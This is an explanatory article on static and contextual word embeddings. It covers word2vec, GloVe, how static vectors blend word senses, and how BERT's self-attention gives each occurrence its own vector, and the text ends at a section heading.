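# Globally and locally acting language models: what static and contextual word representations capture

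## Word senses, word uses and the two kinds of vector

A language model is a computer program that estimates how probable a stretch of text is, for instance by predicting the next word. To do arithmetic on words, it represents each one as a vector, or list of numbers. These vectors are called embeddings and can be static or contextual. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe produce static embeddings, which give a word the same vector wherever it occurs. A contextual encoder, of which BERT is the best known, computes a new vector each time a word appears, using the text around it.

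Linguists use both kinds of vector to study what words mean. Social scientists use them to compare how groups or periods talk about a subject, and computer scientists use them to measure the social prejudices that a model picks up from its training text. The choice of vector can change the results, and studies have reached conflicting results on whether sensitivity to context increases or reduces social bias.

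### The company a word keeps

Static embeddings and contextual encoders share an idea from 1950s linguistics. Martin Joos, Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth noticed that words with similar meanings occur in similar surroundings, which linguists call the distributional hypothesis. For example, "oculist" and "eye-doctor" both tend to occur near "eye" and "examined". *BERT's Conceptual Cartography* (Haket and Daniels, 2024) quotes Firth's famous version, "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." Harris proposed that the amount of difference in meaning between two words corresponds roughly to the amount of difference in their environments.

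*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), illustrates the idea with "ongchoi", a word few English speakers know. Suppose a reader meets ongchoi in sentences about sautéing it with garlic, serving it over rice, and eating its leaves with salty sauces. The reader has seen spinach, chard and collard greens in similar sentences, and so guesses correctly, without a definition, that ongchoi is a leafy green (it is water spinach). A program can make a similar inference by counting neighbouring words.

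*From Word Types to Tokens and Back* (Apidianaki, 2023) traces the idea that a word is known by the company it keeps to Ludwig Wittgenstein, who wrote that the meaning of a word is its use in the language. But Wittgenstein meant use in a situation, with people doing things together, whereas Firth meant the words that habitually occur near it. A program that learns from text alone has only Firth's kind of evidence.

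The number of surrounding words a program learns from also affects which words it represents as similar. Jurafsky and Martin describe an experiment in which Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg looked up the nearest neighbours of "Hogwarts", the school in the Harry Potter books. When the program learned from two words on either side, the neighbours were things of the same type, other fictional schools such as Sunnydale. When it learned from five words on either side, they were words from the same topic, such as the Harry Potter names "Dumbledore" and "Malfoy".

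Whatever window is chosen, words with opposite meanings can also have similar vectors. "Hot" and "cold", for example, both fit the gap in "The water was ___" and appear in much the same contexts elsewhere. The lecture *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) uses this pair to illustrate that similar distribution captures relatedness of topic but leaves out other parts of meaning. Two words with nearby vectors may therefore be synonyms, opposites, or words that often appear together, like "coffee" and "cup".

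### Vectors and the angle between them

The simplest word vector is a row of counts. Jurafsky and Martin count how often certain words occur near certain others in Wikipedia. Two of their columns are enough for a picture:

| Word | Times near "pie" | Times near "computer" |
|---|---|---|
| cherry | 442 | 2 |
| digital | 5 | 1,670 |
| information | 5 | 3,325 |

Each row is a vector with two numbers, which we can plot as an arrow from the origin, with "pie" along one axis and "computer" along the other. The arrow for "cherry" lies close to the "pie" axis, while the arrows for "digital" and "information" lie close to the "computer" axis. The arrow for "information" is about twice as long as the one for "digital" because "information" occurs near "computer" about twice as often, but the two arrows point in nearly the same direction.

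Cosine similarity turns that observation into a number. It is the cosine of the angle between two vectors **v** and **w**:

cos(**v**, **w**) = (**v** · **w**) / (|**v**| |**w**|)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the product of the first numbers plus the product of the second numbers. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, where a length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For "cherry" and "information" the dot product is 442 × 5 + 2 × 3,325 = 8,860, and the lengths are about 442 and 3,325, so the cosine is roughly 0.006 and the arrows are almost at right angles. For "digital" and "information" the cosine is 1.000 to three decimal places, and the angle is less than a tenth of a degree. The textbook includes a third column of counts, for "data", and its cosines are 0.018 and 0.996, a slightly smaller contrast.

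The cosine divides the dot product of two vectors by their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. Frequent words have long vectors because they occur near everything more often, and a raw dot product would make them look similar to almost any word. The cosine runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions), but vectors of counts never give a value below 0 because no count is negative.

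A full count vector has one entry for every word in the vocabulary, often 10,000 to 50,000, and most of the entries are zero. Word2vec and its successors use much shorter vectors, typically of 50 to 1,000 numbers, which can be negative. No single number in such a vector has a clear interpretation, as a count of how often a word appears near "pie" does. A vector's position relative to others in the same space can still be interpreted, which is why much of the research on embeddings relies on comparing cosines.

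### Words, occurrences and senses

Linguists call a word such as "bank", considered as a dictionary entry, a word type, and each appearance of it in a text a token. In writing about language models, "token" also means the unit of text that a model processes, which is often only part of a word. "Occurrence" is therefore a clearer name for one appearance of a word.

A word can also have several senses, or distinct meanings. A "mouse" may be a rodent or a device that moves a cursor. *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* (Grindrod, 2026) gives "bank" as a case of homonymy, in which two unrelated meanings happen to share a spelling and a pronunciation. "Book" is a case of polysemy, in which one word has several related senses. A book that falls on someone's toe is a physical object, while a novelist's greatest book is a piece of writing, and English doesn't use the same word for both by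 coincidence.

Authors define "polysemous" differently. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook draft (2026) applies it to any word with more than one sense, including "bank", and mentions the narrower usage in a footnote. Haber and Poesio (2024), in *Polysemy*, reserve the term for senses that are distinct but related. The narrower usage is more helpful here because averaging two related senses may give something sensible, while averaging the riverside and lender senses of "bank" gives something nobody means by the word.

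Even so, the boundary is not sharp. Haber and Poesio reviewed work from linguistics, behavioural experiments and contextual language models, and concluded that the senses of polysemous words range from nearly identical to as unrelated as those of typical homonyms. It is also unclear whether anyone could list all of a word's senses. Grindrod notes that many theorists consider polysemy open-ended, because speakers can always extend a word to a new sense that others will understand.

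Meaning also shifts in ways too fine for any dictionary to list. Trott and Bergen (2023) note that "runs" evokes rather different movements in "the boy runs" and "the cheetah runs", and that "lemon" may bring different sensations to mind when somebody cuts one and when somebody juggles with one. A separate vector for each dictionary sense would distinguish the meanings of "bank" but not these uses of "runs". A vector for each occurrence could in principle capture both kinds of difference, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

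### One vector for "bank", or one for each use

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the examples "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money" and "The swimmer sat on the river bank." A static model looks up "bank" in a table with a single row for the word, so both occurrences get the same vector and the cosine between them is exactly 1. Because that vector represents both the lender and the riverside, it is a blend of the two meanings.

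A contextual encoder takes the whole sentence as input and computes the vector for "bank" from the words around it. The two sentences produce different vectors because "withdraw" and "money" influence the result in one, and "swimmer" and "river" in the other. A static embedding is a function of the word alone, while a contextual vector is a function of the entire text and the word's position in it. Apidianaki illustrates the same contrast with a bug in one's soup and a bug in one's code.

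Static models learn entirely from context, but they use it only during training. Word2vec, for example, adjusts its vectors by predicting which words occur near which. *A BERT Framework to Sentiment Analysis of Tweets* describes it as trained on a word's neighbours and afterwards used without them. A contextual encoder uses the surrounding words both during training and afterwards.

### "Global" and "local"

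Because of this difference, static embeddings can be called "globally acting" and contextual encoders "locally acting". A word's static vector is shaped by all of the word's uses and represents them all, whereas a contextual vector represents a single occurrence in a text. These labels are descriptive, and few researchers use them. Most papers use "static" and "contextual" (or "contextualized"), and some use "type-level" and "token-level". "Global" is occasionally used in this sense. Liu (2020), in *A Survey on Contextual Embeddings*, refers to word2vec vectors as global word representations, and Haket and Daniels write that static models learn a global representation and ignore local information about context.

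The name GloVe can mislead people reading across this literature. It is short for Global Vectors, but Pennington, Socher and Manning (2014) chose it because their model works directly from statistics of the whole corpus, the body of text on which it trains. The model first counts how often each word occurs near each other word across the corpus, then fits vectors to those counts. Pennington et al. contrast this with "local context window" methods, which pass through the text one small window at a time. Their main example is skip-gram, one of the two algorithms in word2vec.

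Word2vec is local in Pennington and colleagues' terms, which describe how a program collects its evidence during training. "Globally acting" describes how widely the finished vector applies. Word2vec and GloVe are both globally acting because they give each word a single fixed vector for all its uses.

### From word2vec to the models of 2026

Researchers were building vectors from word counts well before neural networks became the standard method. Latent semantic analysis, which compresses a table of words and documents into shorter vectors, dates from 1990. The modern period began in 2013, when Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, which was fast enough to train on very large corpora. Stanford researchers released GloVe in 2014. Another static model, fastText, followed in 2017. It builds a word's vector partly from fragments of the word's spelling, so it can produce vectors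 for words that were not in its training data.

Contextual vectors came into wide use in 2018 with two models. ELMo, from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, used recurrent networks, which process a text one word after another. Google's BERT, released that October, used the transformer, a design from 2017 in which every position in a text can draw directly on every other. (Papers often date BERT to 2019, the year of its formal publication.)

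Static embeddings remained in use after contextual models appeared. *TextEssence* (2021), which presents a tool for comparing word use between collections of text, gives three reasons to use them. They need so little compute that they can be trained from scratch on a single collection, so they reflect only that collection. Researchers also understood better what static vectors capture than what contextual ones do. Finally, a static vector summarizes all of a word's uses, which suits questions about a whole corpus. The second reason has weakened since 2021 as work on contextual models has accumulated, but the other two still hold.

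Some researchers use both kinds of vector in the same study. *The structure of spontaneous speech changes in Alzheimer's disease*, a study of English and Greek speakers, used fastText vectors for content words taken on their own and BERT vectors that depend on the words before and after.

Static vectors are now also used as small, fast substitutes for large models. Model2Vec, released in 2024, runs a vocabulary through a contextual encoder once and stores the resulting vectors in a table. These vectors are static, although a contextual model produced them, and the encoder is no longer needed. Looking up a word takes a tiny fraction of the computation that a transformer needs, which suits search and classification on cheap hardware.

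Newer contextual encoders include ModernBERT, which Answer.AI, LightOn and their collaborators released in December 2024. It accepts inputs of up to 8,192 tokens, compared with 512 for the original BERT. *Word Embedding Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) lists embedding models from OpenAI, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence that also adapt to context. These embedding models usually return one vector for a whole passage, and people mostly use them for search.

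The generative models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are contextual too. To produce text, they compute a vector for every token, and *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) accordingly describes contextual embeddings as a by-product of modern language models. One difference from BERT that matters for studying words is that a typical generative model works from left to right, so the vector at each position depends only on the token there and those before it.

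A left-to-right model computes its vector for a word from only that word and the words before it. This does no harm in "The swimmer sat on the river bank", because the helpful words come first. In "I need to go to the bank to withdraw some money", however, the model computes its vector for "bank" without using "to withdraw some money". BERT uses the words on both sides. Jurafsky and Martin observe that vectors from models like BERT seem to work particularly well as representations, which helps explain why so much research on word meaning still relies on them.

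## How a static embedding merges the senses of a word

The arithmetic of training shows how the single static vector for "bank" combines the word's lender and riverside senses, and how much of each it retains.

### Skip-gram, one pair at a time

Jurafsky and Martin explain word2vec's skip-gram algorithm in their chapter *Embeddings*. The program learns to predict whether one word is likely to appear near another. It improves its predictions by adjusting a large set of numbers, and the purpose of the training is to produce those numbers, which are the word vectors.

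The program stores two randomly initialized vectors for each word, a target vector **w** for when the word is the target and a context vector **c** for when it is a neighbour of the target. The chapter's example is the phrase "tablespoon of apricot jam, a". With a window of two words on either side, the target "apricot" forms true pairs with "tablespoon", "of", "jam" and "a". For each true pair, the program also forms false pairs by matching "apricot" with a few random words, such as "aardvark" and "seven".

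This use of false pairs is called negative sampling. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues introduced it in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) because comparing each target with the whole vocabulary would take far too long. They found that 5 to 20 random words per true pair worked well on small collections of text, and 2 to 5 on large ones. They also skipped most occurrences of very common words, since almost every word occurs near "the". On a billion words of news, with five random words per true pair, skipping cut training time from 38 minutes to 14 and left accuracy on an analogy test about the same.

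To score a pair, the program takes the dot product of the two vectors and squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

P(true pair) = σ(**w** · **c**) = 1 / (1 + e^(−**w** · **c**))

A dot product of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a dot product of 3 gives 0.95. Training tries to make the probability high for true pairs and low for false ones, which means minimizing

L = −[log σ(**w** · **c**₊) + Σ log σ(−**w** · **c**₋)]

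where **c**₊ belongs to the real neighbour and the sum runs over the random words' vectors **c**₋. After each true pair and its false companions, the program changes the target vector as follows, with η a small step size:

new **w** = **w** + η { [1 − σ(**w** · **c**₊)] **c**₊ − Σ σ(**w** · **c**₋) **c**₋ }

The program adds a little of the context vector for "jam" to the vector for "apricot" and subtracts a little of the context vectors for "aardvark" and "seven". It scales each context vector by a multiplier that depends on how wrong the prediction was. At the start, the dot products are near 0, so each multiplier is about 0.5. Once the program gives "jam" a probability of 0.95, the multiplier for "jam" falls to 0.05. The context vectors change by the same rule with the roles swapped. After training, users either discard the context vectors or add each one to its word's target vector, which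 leaves one vector per word.

When the program reaches "go to the bank to withdraw some money", it adds some of the vector for "withdraw" to the vector for "bank". When it reaches "sat on the river bank", it adds some of the vector for "river" to the same vector. Neither the score nor the update distinguishes between the two senses. The more common sense contributes more additions, but each one shrinks as the program gets better at predicting that sense's usual neighbours, so the final mix may not exactly match how often each sense occurs.

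### GloVe and the table of counts

GloVe mixes the senses even earlier, in the table of counts it builds before fitting its vectors. The entry X_ij is the number of times word j occurs near word i, so the row for "bank" combines the neighbours of all its senses.

Pennington and colleagues built their objective on ratios of probabilities. In a corpus of six billion words, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to occur near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" was only 0.085 times as likely. For "water", which goes with both, the ratio was 1.36, and for "fashion", which goes with neither, it was 0.96. The ratio therefore picks out the words that distinguish ice from steam. Pennington and colleagues wanted the difference between two word vectors to carry these ratios, and a dot product can do so if it matches the logarithm of a count, because subtracting logarithms is the same as dividing. GloVe therefore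 looks for vectors that satisfy, as nearly as possible,

**w**_i · **c**_j + b_i + b_j = log X_ij

The two b terms are adjustable numbers, one for each word, that mostly absorb how frequent the words are. The program minimizes the squared errors, with a weight on each:

J = Σ f(X_ij) (**w**_i · **c**_j + b_i + b_j − log X_ij)²

The weight f is (X/100)^(3/4) for a count X below 100 and 1 for higher counts. A pair that occurs ten times gets a weight of 0.18, so chance co-occurrences have little influence. A pair that never occurs gets a weight of 0, which avoids taking the logarithm of zero and lets training skip the 75 to 95 per cent of the table that is zeros.

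### What it means to factorize the table

Factorizing a table means writing it as the product of two smaller ones. Here the smaller tables are the list of target vectors and the list of context vectors, and the dot product of one vector from each list reproduces one cell of the big table. GloVe does this explicitly. Skip-gram never builds a table, but Levy and Goldberg (2014) proved in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that it implicitly factorizes one.

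Their argument looks at a single word w and a single neighbour c. Write #(w,c) for the number of times they form a true pair, #(w) and #(c) for the number of pairs each takes part in, and |D| for the total number of pairs. If the program draws k random words per true pair, in proportion to their frequency, then w and c will also form a false pair about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true pairs' share of all these cases, and that happens when

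**w** · **c** = log [ #(w,c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c)) ] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is the logarithm of how many times more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a text yields a million pairs, of which "bank" appears in 1,000 and "river" in 2,000. By chance, they would occur together twice. If they occur together 40 times, the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0, and with k = 5 the ideal dot product is log 4, or about 1.4.

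The result is exact only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its own best value. Real vectors are much too short for that. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, so the full table had about 36 billion cells. Skip-gram therefore finds an approximation, and its training objective penalizes errors on frequent pairs more than errors on rare ones. With 1,000 numbers per vector, it came within 6 to 7 per cent of the best possible value of that objective. With 100 numbers, the gap was as much as 39 per cent.

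GloVe produces a similar table. Its dot products would also approximate PMI if each b term equaled the logarithm of its word's total count, up to a constant. But training can give the b terms other values, so the two tables are not identical.

In both methods, the row for "bank" adds the neighbour counts for the lender sense to those for the riverside sense. But the methods work with logarithms, and the logarithm of a sum is not the sum of the logarithms, so it isn't obvious that the vector for "bank" is a simple combination of a lender vector and a riverside vector.

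### A weighted average of the senses

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that it is. In the final version of the paper they showed that, under a certain model of how text comes about, an ambiguous word's vector is approximately the average of its sense vectors, weighted by frequency. For a word that occurs f1 times in one sense and f2 times in another,

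**v** = [f1/(f1+f2)] **s**1 + [f2/(f1+f2)] **s**2

The sense vectors **s**1 and **s**2 are hypothetical. They are the vectors that the two senses would have received if English spelled them differently.

In this simple model of text, each short window has a topic, represented by a vector **c** drawn at random from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. The words in the window are chosen independently given the topic. A word with vector **v** appears with a probability proportional to e^(**c** · **v**), so words whose vectors point in the same direction as **c** are likely to appear. The model also assumes that the constant that makes these probabilities add up to 1 can depend on **c** only through its length, and in a particular exponential form. The model has no grammar or word order and is meant to capture only which words tend to appear together.

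The proof has two steps. First, imagine guessing the topic of a window. If the only clue is that the window contains the word w, the assumptions make the best guess a fixed matrix times **v**, the vector for w. If all the words in the window are known, the best guess is another fixed matrix times the sum of their vectors. Averaging the second guess over every window that contains w has to give the first guess, because learning more about a window cannot change what one expects on average. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

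**v** = A × (average of the word vectors in windows containing w)

where the matrix A is the same for every word.

The second step splits the windows that contain "bank" by sense. A share f1/(f1+f2) of them use the first sense, and the rest use the second. The average over all the windows is therefore the average for the first sense times its share, plus the average for the second times its share. Multiplying by a matrix preserves weighted sums, so the vectors combine with the same weights.

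### What the average looks like

Suppose a word has two unrelated senses whose vectors have length 1 and stand at right angles. If 90 per cent of its uses have the first sense, the formula gives **v** = 0.9 **s**1 + 0.1 **s**2. The length of this vector is √(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.906, so its cosine with the first sense is 0.9/0.906 = 0.994, and its cosine with the second is 0.1/0.906 = 0.110. Other splits work the same way:

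| Share of the two senses | Cosine with the commoner sense | Cosine with the rarer sense |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 70/30 | 0.919 | 0.394 |
| 90/10 | 0.994 | 0.110 |
| 99/1 | 1.000 | 0.010 |

With a 50/50 mix of the two senses, the vector lies 45 degrees from each and represents neither well. At 90/10, it lies about 6 degrees from the common sense, and the other sense is hard to detect from cosines alone.

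When the two senses are related, however, a word's vector can be similar to the rarer sense even if the word is seldom used that way. If the two sense vectors have a cosine of 0.6 with each other, a blend of 90% the common sense and 10% the rarer one has a cosine of 0.66 with the rarer sense. That cosine would still be 0.6 if the word never occurred in the rarer sense.

### Does the formula hold for real vectors?

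The first step of the proof implies that a single matrix should turn every word's average context into that word's vector, which can be tested without a list of senses. Arora and colleagues computed average contexts from a large body of text and found the matrix that best mapped them to GloVe vectors. The mapped averages had a mean cosine of 0.94 to 0.96 with the real vectors, depending on how much text went into the averages. Without the matrix, the mean cosine was only about 0.58. Because the same matrix was used for the whole vocabulary, this is good evidence that a static vector is close to a summary of a word's average context.

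A more direct test needs an ambiguous word whose separate sense vectors are known. Arora and colleagues created such words by picking two unrelated words, replacing every occurrence of either with one invented word, and training a vector for it. In the first version of the paper, this vector almost always lay near the plane containing the two original vectors. The cosine of the angle between the vector and the plane averaged 0.97, compared with about 0.08 for a random direction in 300 dimensions. In the final version, they fused many pairs in the same corpus and compared the new vectors with the formula's predictions. The fit was good when they fused a few pairs and weakened as they fused more. This is expected, because the formula treats the vectors of the surrounding words as fixed, and fusing thousands of pairs changes those too.

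So fused words do blend, but the weights are less certain. In the first version of the paper, the more common word kept a weight of about 1, and the rarer word's weight fell only with the logarithm of how much rarer it was. PMI explains why. Suppose "river" occurs only near the riverside sense of "bank", and that sense makes up a tenth of the uses. Merging the senses doesn't change how often "river" and "bank" occur together, but it makes "bank" ten times as common as the riverside sense alone, so the PMI drops by log 10, or 2.3. A PMI of 5 would fall to 2.7, so the rare sense would keep more than half of its association with "river" despite supplying only a tenth of the uses. For the neighbours of the common sense, the drop is just 0.1. From this, Arora and colleagues derived approximate weights of 1 − a·log(1+r) for the more common word and 1 − b·log(1+1/r) for the rarer one, where r is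 the rarer word's frequency divided by the more common word's, and a and b are small constants. If both constants were 0.1, a 90/10 split would give weights of 0.99 and 0.77, whereas weights proportional to frequency would be 0.9 and 0.1.

Evidence from real ambiguous words falls between the two answers. In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used Wikipedia links to label word senses. An "apple" that links to the fruit's page counts as food, and one that links to the company's page counts as an organization. They trained ordinary skip-gram vectors on this text, along with a separate vector for each labelled sense. They then added each word's sense vectors together in two ways, with equal weights and with weights proportional to each sense's frequency. A small neural network had to identify every class a word belonged to, out of 34, from its vector alone.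 With 300 numbers per vector, it scored 0.832 on the equal sums, 0.787 on the ordinary vectors and 0.752 on the frequency-weighted sums (1 would be perfect).

Ordinary vectors thus seem to give rare senses more weight than their frequency alone would, but less than they give common senses. This inference is indirect because classification scores are not weights, but it agrees with the logarithmic argument that strict averaging gives rare senses too little weight. The cosines in the table above are probably too low for the rarer sense, and the frequency-weighted formula is best treated as a first approximation.

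### Getting the senses back out

If a vector is a weighted sum, perhaps the sum can be undone. For one word on its own it can't, because there are infinitely many ways to write a vector as the sum of two others. Arora and colleagues got round this by decomposing all the words together. They assumed that a limited stock of directions, which they called atoms of discourse, would serve for the entire vocabulary, and that each word would need only a few of them:

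**v** = α1 **a**1 + α2 **a**2 + … + noise, with at most five of the α's different from zero

This technique is called sparse coding. An algorithm starts from a guess at the atoms, finds the best few for each word, adjusts the atoms to fit the words better, and repeats. The method works because words share atoms. "Trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat" all need a clothing atom, so the algorithm has plenty of evidence for one, which it can then also use for "tie". About 2,000 atoms gave the best results for vectors of 300 numbers.

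For "tie", the algorithm found the clothing atom, two atoms for sport (one near "season" and "league", another near "goalless" and "equaliser") and an atom for wires and cables. The fifth was an atom for opera singers, which looks like a mistake. For "bank", one atom lay near "hsbc" and "citibank" and another near "river" and "tributaries", the two senses that the static vector had merged. The other three lay near "believe" and "why", "masjid" and "bazar", and "occult" and "freemasonry". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the last atom or two are often wrong. The atoms were fairly stable across runs. When the researchers ran the algorithm five times from different random starts, about two thirds of the atoms in one run had a near-duplicate in the others. About a tenth of the atoms had no discernible meaning.

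A test similar to a police line-up measured how well this worked. The program received one of 200 ambiguous words and a list of 20 senses, some belonging to the word and the rest taken at random from other words. When it picked four senses, 63 per cent of its picks were right, and it found 70 per cent of the true senses. Graduate students who were not native speakers of English did about as well. Replacing the original vectors with GloVe or word2vec vectors made the results only slightly worse. The test is generous, however, because a random sense from another word is usually easy to rule out. The score shows that the program can separate senses as different as clothing and football, but it is little evidence that the program can make finer distinctions.

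Close senses are harder to separate. *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings* (Khodak, Risteski and colleagues, 2017) used the method to build French and Russian versions of WordNet, a large database of word senses. WordNet has far more senses than the couple of thousand atoms used, and asking for more than a few thousand atoms only produced repetitive ones. An atom therefore stands for a topic, and two senses that belong to the same topic share it. Khodak and colleagues added a step that looks for a tight cluster of words close both to the ambiguous word and to one of its atoms. This step could separate the use of "fox" for the television station Fox News from its use for the film company 20th Century Fox. But they still describe small distinctions as difficult to recover, partly because a few senses of a word usually account for most of its uses.

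Static embeddings also capture rare senses poorly. In the Wikipedia experiment, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that their classifier recognized most senses in ordinary vectors, but its success dropped sharply when a sense made up less than about 30 per cent of a word's uses. It also did worse on words with many senses, and for words with more than three classes it recovered only 60 to 70 per cent of the classes. More text did not solve the problem. Published GloVe and fastText vectors, trained on much larger collections, did worse on the words they shared with the experiment than equal-weighted sums of sense vectors did.

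Even so, the merged vector retains evidence that it combines several senses. From the vector alone, a neural network could tell whether a word had one class or several 81 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for a guess based on the word's frequency. Cosine similarity is a poor way to detect that evidence. A classifier that relied on a word's nearest neighbours did worse than the neural network, and did even worse with longer vectors. Comparing cosines may therefore miss a sense that the vector contains, along with any social bias attached to it. This is one reason some people train a separate vector for each sense.

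For many practical purposes, losing rare senses hardly matters, and it can even help. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also tested their vectors on five ordinary language tasks, such as judging whether a review was positive. The frequency-weighted sums did best of the three, although they were the worst at preserving rare senses. In one sentence about an announcement made on a Friday, the equal-weighted vector led the program to label "Friday" a location, because there is also a Friday Mountain. The frequency-weighted vector retained very little of the mountain sense, and the program correctly labeled the word a time. Tasks like these seldom depend on a rare sense, so they don't measure how much losing it would hurt performance on a text about the mountain.

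## How a contextual encoder gives each use its own vector

Like word2vec, BERT stores one fixed vector for "bank", but BERT uses it only as a starting point. Each of its layers, twelve in the standard version, then revises the vector by mixing in information from the other words in the text.

### From text to starting vectors

BERT first splits a text into word pieces, using a vocabulary of 30,000 pieces. Common words such as "bank" are single pieces, and rarer words are split into several. Potts's lecture slides, *Contextual word representations*, include the example of "Snuffleupagus", which becomes six pieces. Each piece gets its own vector, and researchers who want one vector for the whole word often average them.

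For each piece, BERT looks up a vector of 768 numbers in its input layer. It adds a second vector for the piece's position in the text and, because BERT can take two passages at once, a third for whether the piece belongs to the first or second passage. BERT needs the position vector because its later steps don't otherwise take word order into account. Without it, "dog" would get the same final vector in "dog bites man" as in "man bites dog". BERT has only 512 position vectors, so it can take at most 512 tokens.

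### Mixing in the neighbours

Self-attention is the step that combines the vectors of different words. In the simplified version that Jurafsky and Martin use to introduce it, it replaces each word's vector with a weighted average of the vectors in the text, including the word's own.

A toy example shows the effect. Suppose that vectors have only two numbers, the first for money and the second for rivers. "Money" is (1, 0), "river" is (0, 1), and "bank" starts halfway between them at (0.5, 0.5). Each use of "bank" has one neighbour, and the average gives a weight of 0.6 to "bank" itself and 0.4 to the neighbour:

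near "river": 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7)

near "money": 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (1, 0) = (0.7, 0.3)

The cosine between the two uses of "bank" has fallen from 1 to 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72. In the first use, the cosine between "bank" and "river" has risen from 0.71 to 0.92, and the cosine between "bank" and "money" has fallen from 0.71 to 0.39.

The toy example takes the weights as given, whereas an encoder computes them afresh for every text. It also uses one neighbour instead of a whole passage, and two numbers per vector instead of 768. Repeating the calculation makes the two words harder to tell apart. In the first round, "river" also changes, from (0, 1) to (0.2, 0.8), because "bank" is its neighbour. After a second round, "bank" is (0.26, 0.74) and "river" is (0.24, 0.76), and a few more rounds would make them practically identical. A real layer has other parts that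 help to keep words distinct.

### Queries, keys and values

The full version of self-attention comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer. Self-attention multiplies each word's current vector **x** by three matrices, grids of numbers set during training, to make three new vectors. The query **q** represents the word when the encoder updates it. The key **k** represents the word when the encoder calculates how much it should contribute to another word. The value **v** is what the word contributes.

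To update word i, the encoder compares its query with the key of every word j in the text:

score_ij = (**q**_i · **k**_j) / √d

Here d is the number of entries in a key, 64 in BERT. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

α_ij = e^(score_ij) / Σ_m e^(score_im)

The output for word i is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j α_ij **v**_j. With the queries, keys and values of all the words stacked into tables Q, K and V, the whole calculation fits on one line:

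Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the toy example, the weights would be 0.6 and 0.4 if the score of "bank" with itself were 0.405 higher than its score with the neighbour, because e^0.405 is 1.5 and 1.5/(1.5 + 1) is 0.6. If the scores were dot products of the original vectors, both would be 0.5, and the two words would get equal weights. With the matrices, the encoder doesn't have to rely on overall similarity. "River" can have a large weight in the update of "bank" because it settles which sense is meant, even if the two words have rather different vectors. Separate queries and keys also allow "bank" to have a small weight in the update of "river" when "river" has a large weight in the update of "bank".

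Dividing by √d keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Vaswani and colleagues point out that if the entries of a query and a key are independent random numbers with variance 1, their dot product has variance d. For d = 64, typical scores would therefore differ by around 8, giving one word e^8, or about 3,000, times the weight of another. Dividing by √64 reduces the difference to around 1 and the ratio to about 2.7. Extreme weights hinder training because small changes to the matrices then have almost no effect on the result, which provides little information about how to adjust them.

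Each layer of BERT carries out this calculation in twelve parallel attention heads, each with its own matrices. The encoder joins their outputs, of 64 numbers each, into one vector of 768 and multiplies it by another matrix. One head can draw on a word's grammatical partner while another draws on a clue to its sense. Vaswani and colleagues inspected the weights in their own translation model and thought that many heads followed the grammar or meaning of the sentence, although they based this on selected examples.

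Self-attention compares distant words as directly as adjacent ones. In Jurafsky and Martin's sentence "I walked along the pond, and noticed one of the trees along the bank", the best clue to the meaning of "bank" is "pond", nine words earlier. A skip-gram model with a window of five words would never pair the two.

### The rest of the layer

The encoder adds the output of self-attention to the old vector, a step called a residual connection. In the toy example, the riverside "bank" would become (0.5, 0.5) + (0.3, 0.7) = (0.8, 1.2), and the lender "bank" would become (1.2, 0.8). The cosine between them would be 0.92, compared with 0.72 without the residual connection, because both still contain the original vector for "bank". The residual connection carries a word's starting vector forward, so each layer has to supply only a change to it.

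Next, the encoder rescales the vector so that its entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, apart from some adjustments set in training. This keeps the numbers in a manageable range as they pass through many layers. (It makes no sense in the toy, since it would turn any vector of two different numbers into (1, −1) or (−1, 1).)

The vector then goes through a small neural network, the feed-forward step, which expands it to 3,072 numbers, applies a simple function to each one, and compresses the result back to 768. In Vaswani and colleagues' original design, the function replaces negative numbers with zero:

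FFN(**x**) = max(0, **x**W₁ + **b**₁)W₂ + **b**₂

BERT uses a smoother function in its feed-forward step. A second residual connection and another rescaling complete the layer. The feed-forward step treats each word separately, so only self-attention moves information between words. But self-attention has already added something of "river" to the vector for "bank" before the feed-forward step, which can then respond to the combination in ways that a weighted average can't.

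The next layer repeats the process with its own matrices. Because every word's vector has changed, "bank" can now receive information indirectly. In "The swimmer sat on the river bank", the first layer may mix some of "swimmer" into "river", and the second may pass it on to "bank". The measured dependence of the vectors on context differs from layer to layer.

The encoder produces a vector for "bank" at every layer, so researchers have to choose which to use. Many take the last layer or average the last four. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced the model, compared several choices for finding the names of people, places and organizations in news text. The vectors from the input layer scored 91.0 out of 100, those from the last layer 94.9, and the last four layers joined end to end 96.1. These scores probably understate the benefit of context, because Devlin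 and colleagues fed each set of vectors into a second network that could itself use the surrounding words.

### Learning by filling in blanks

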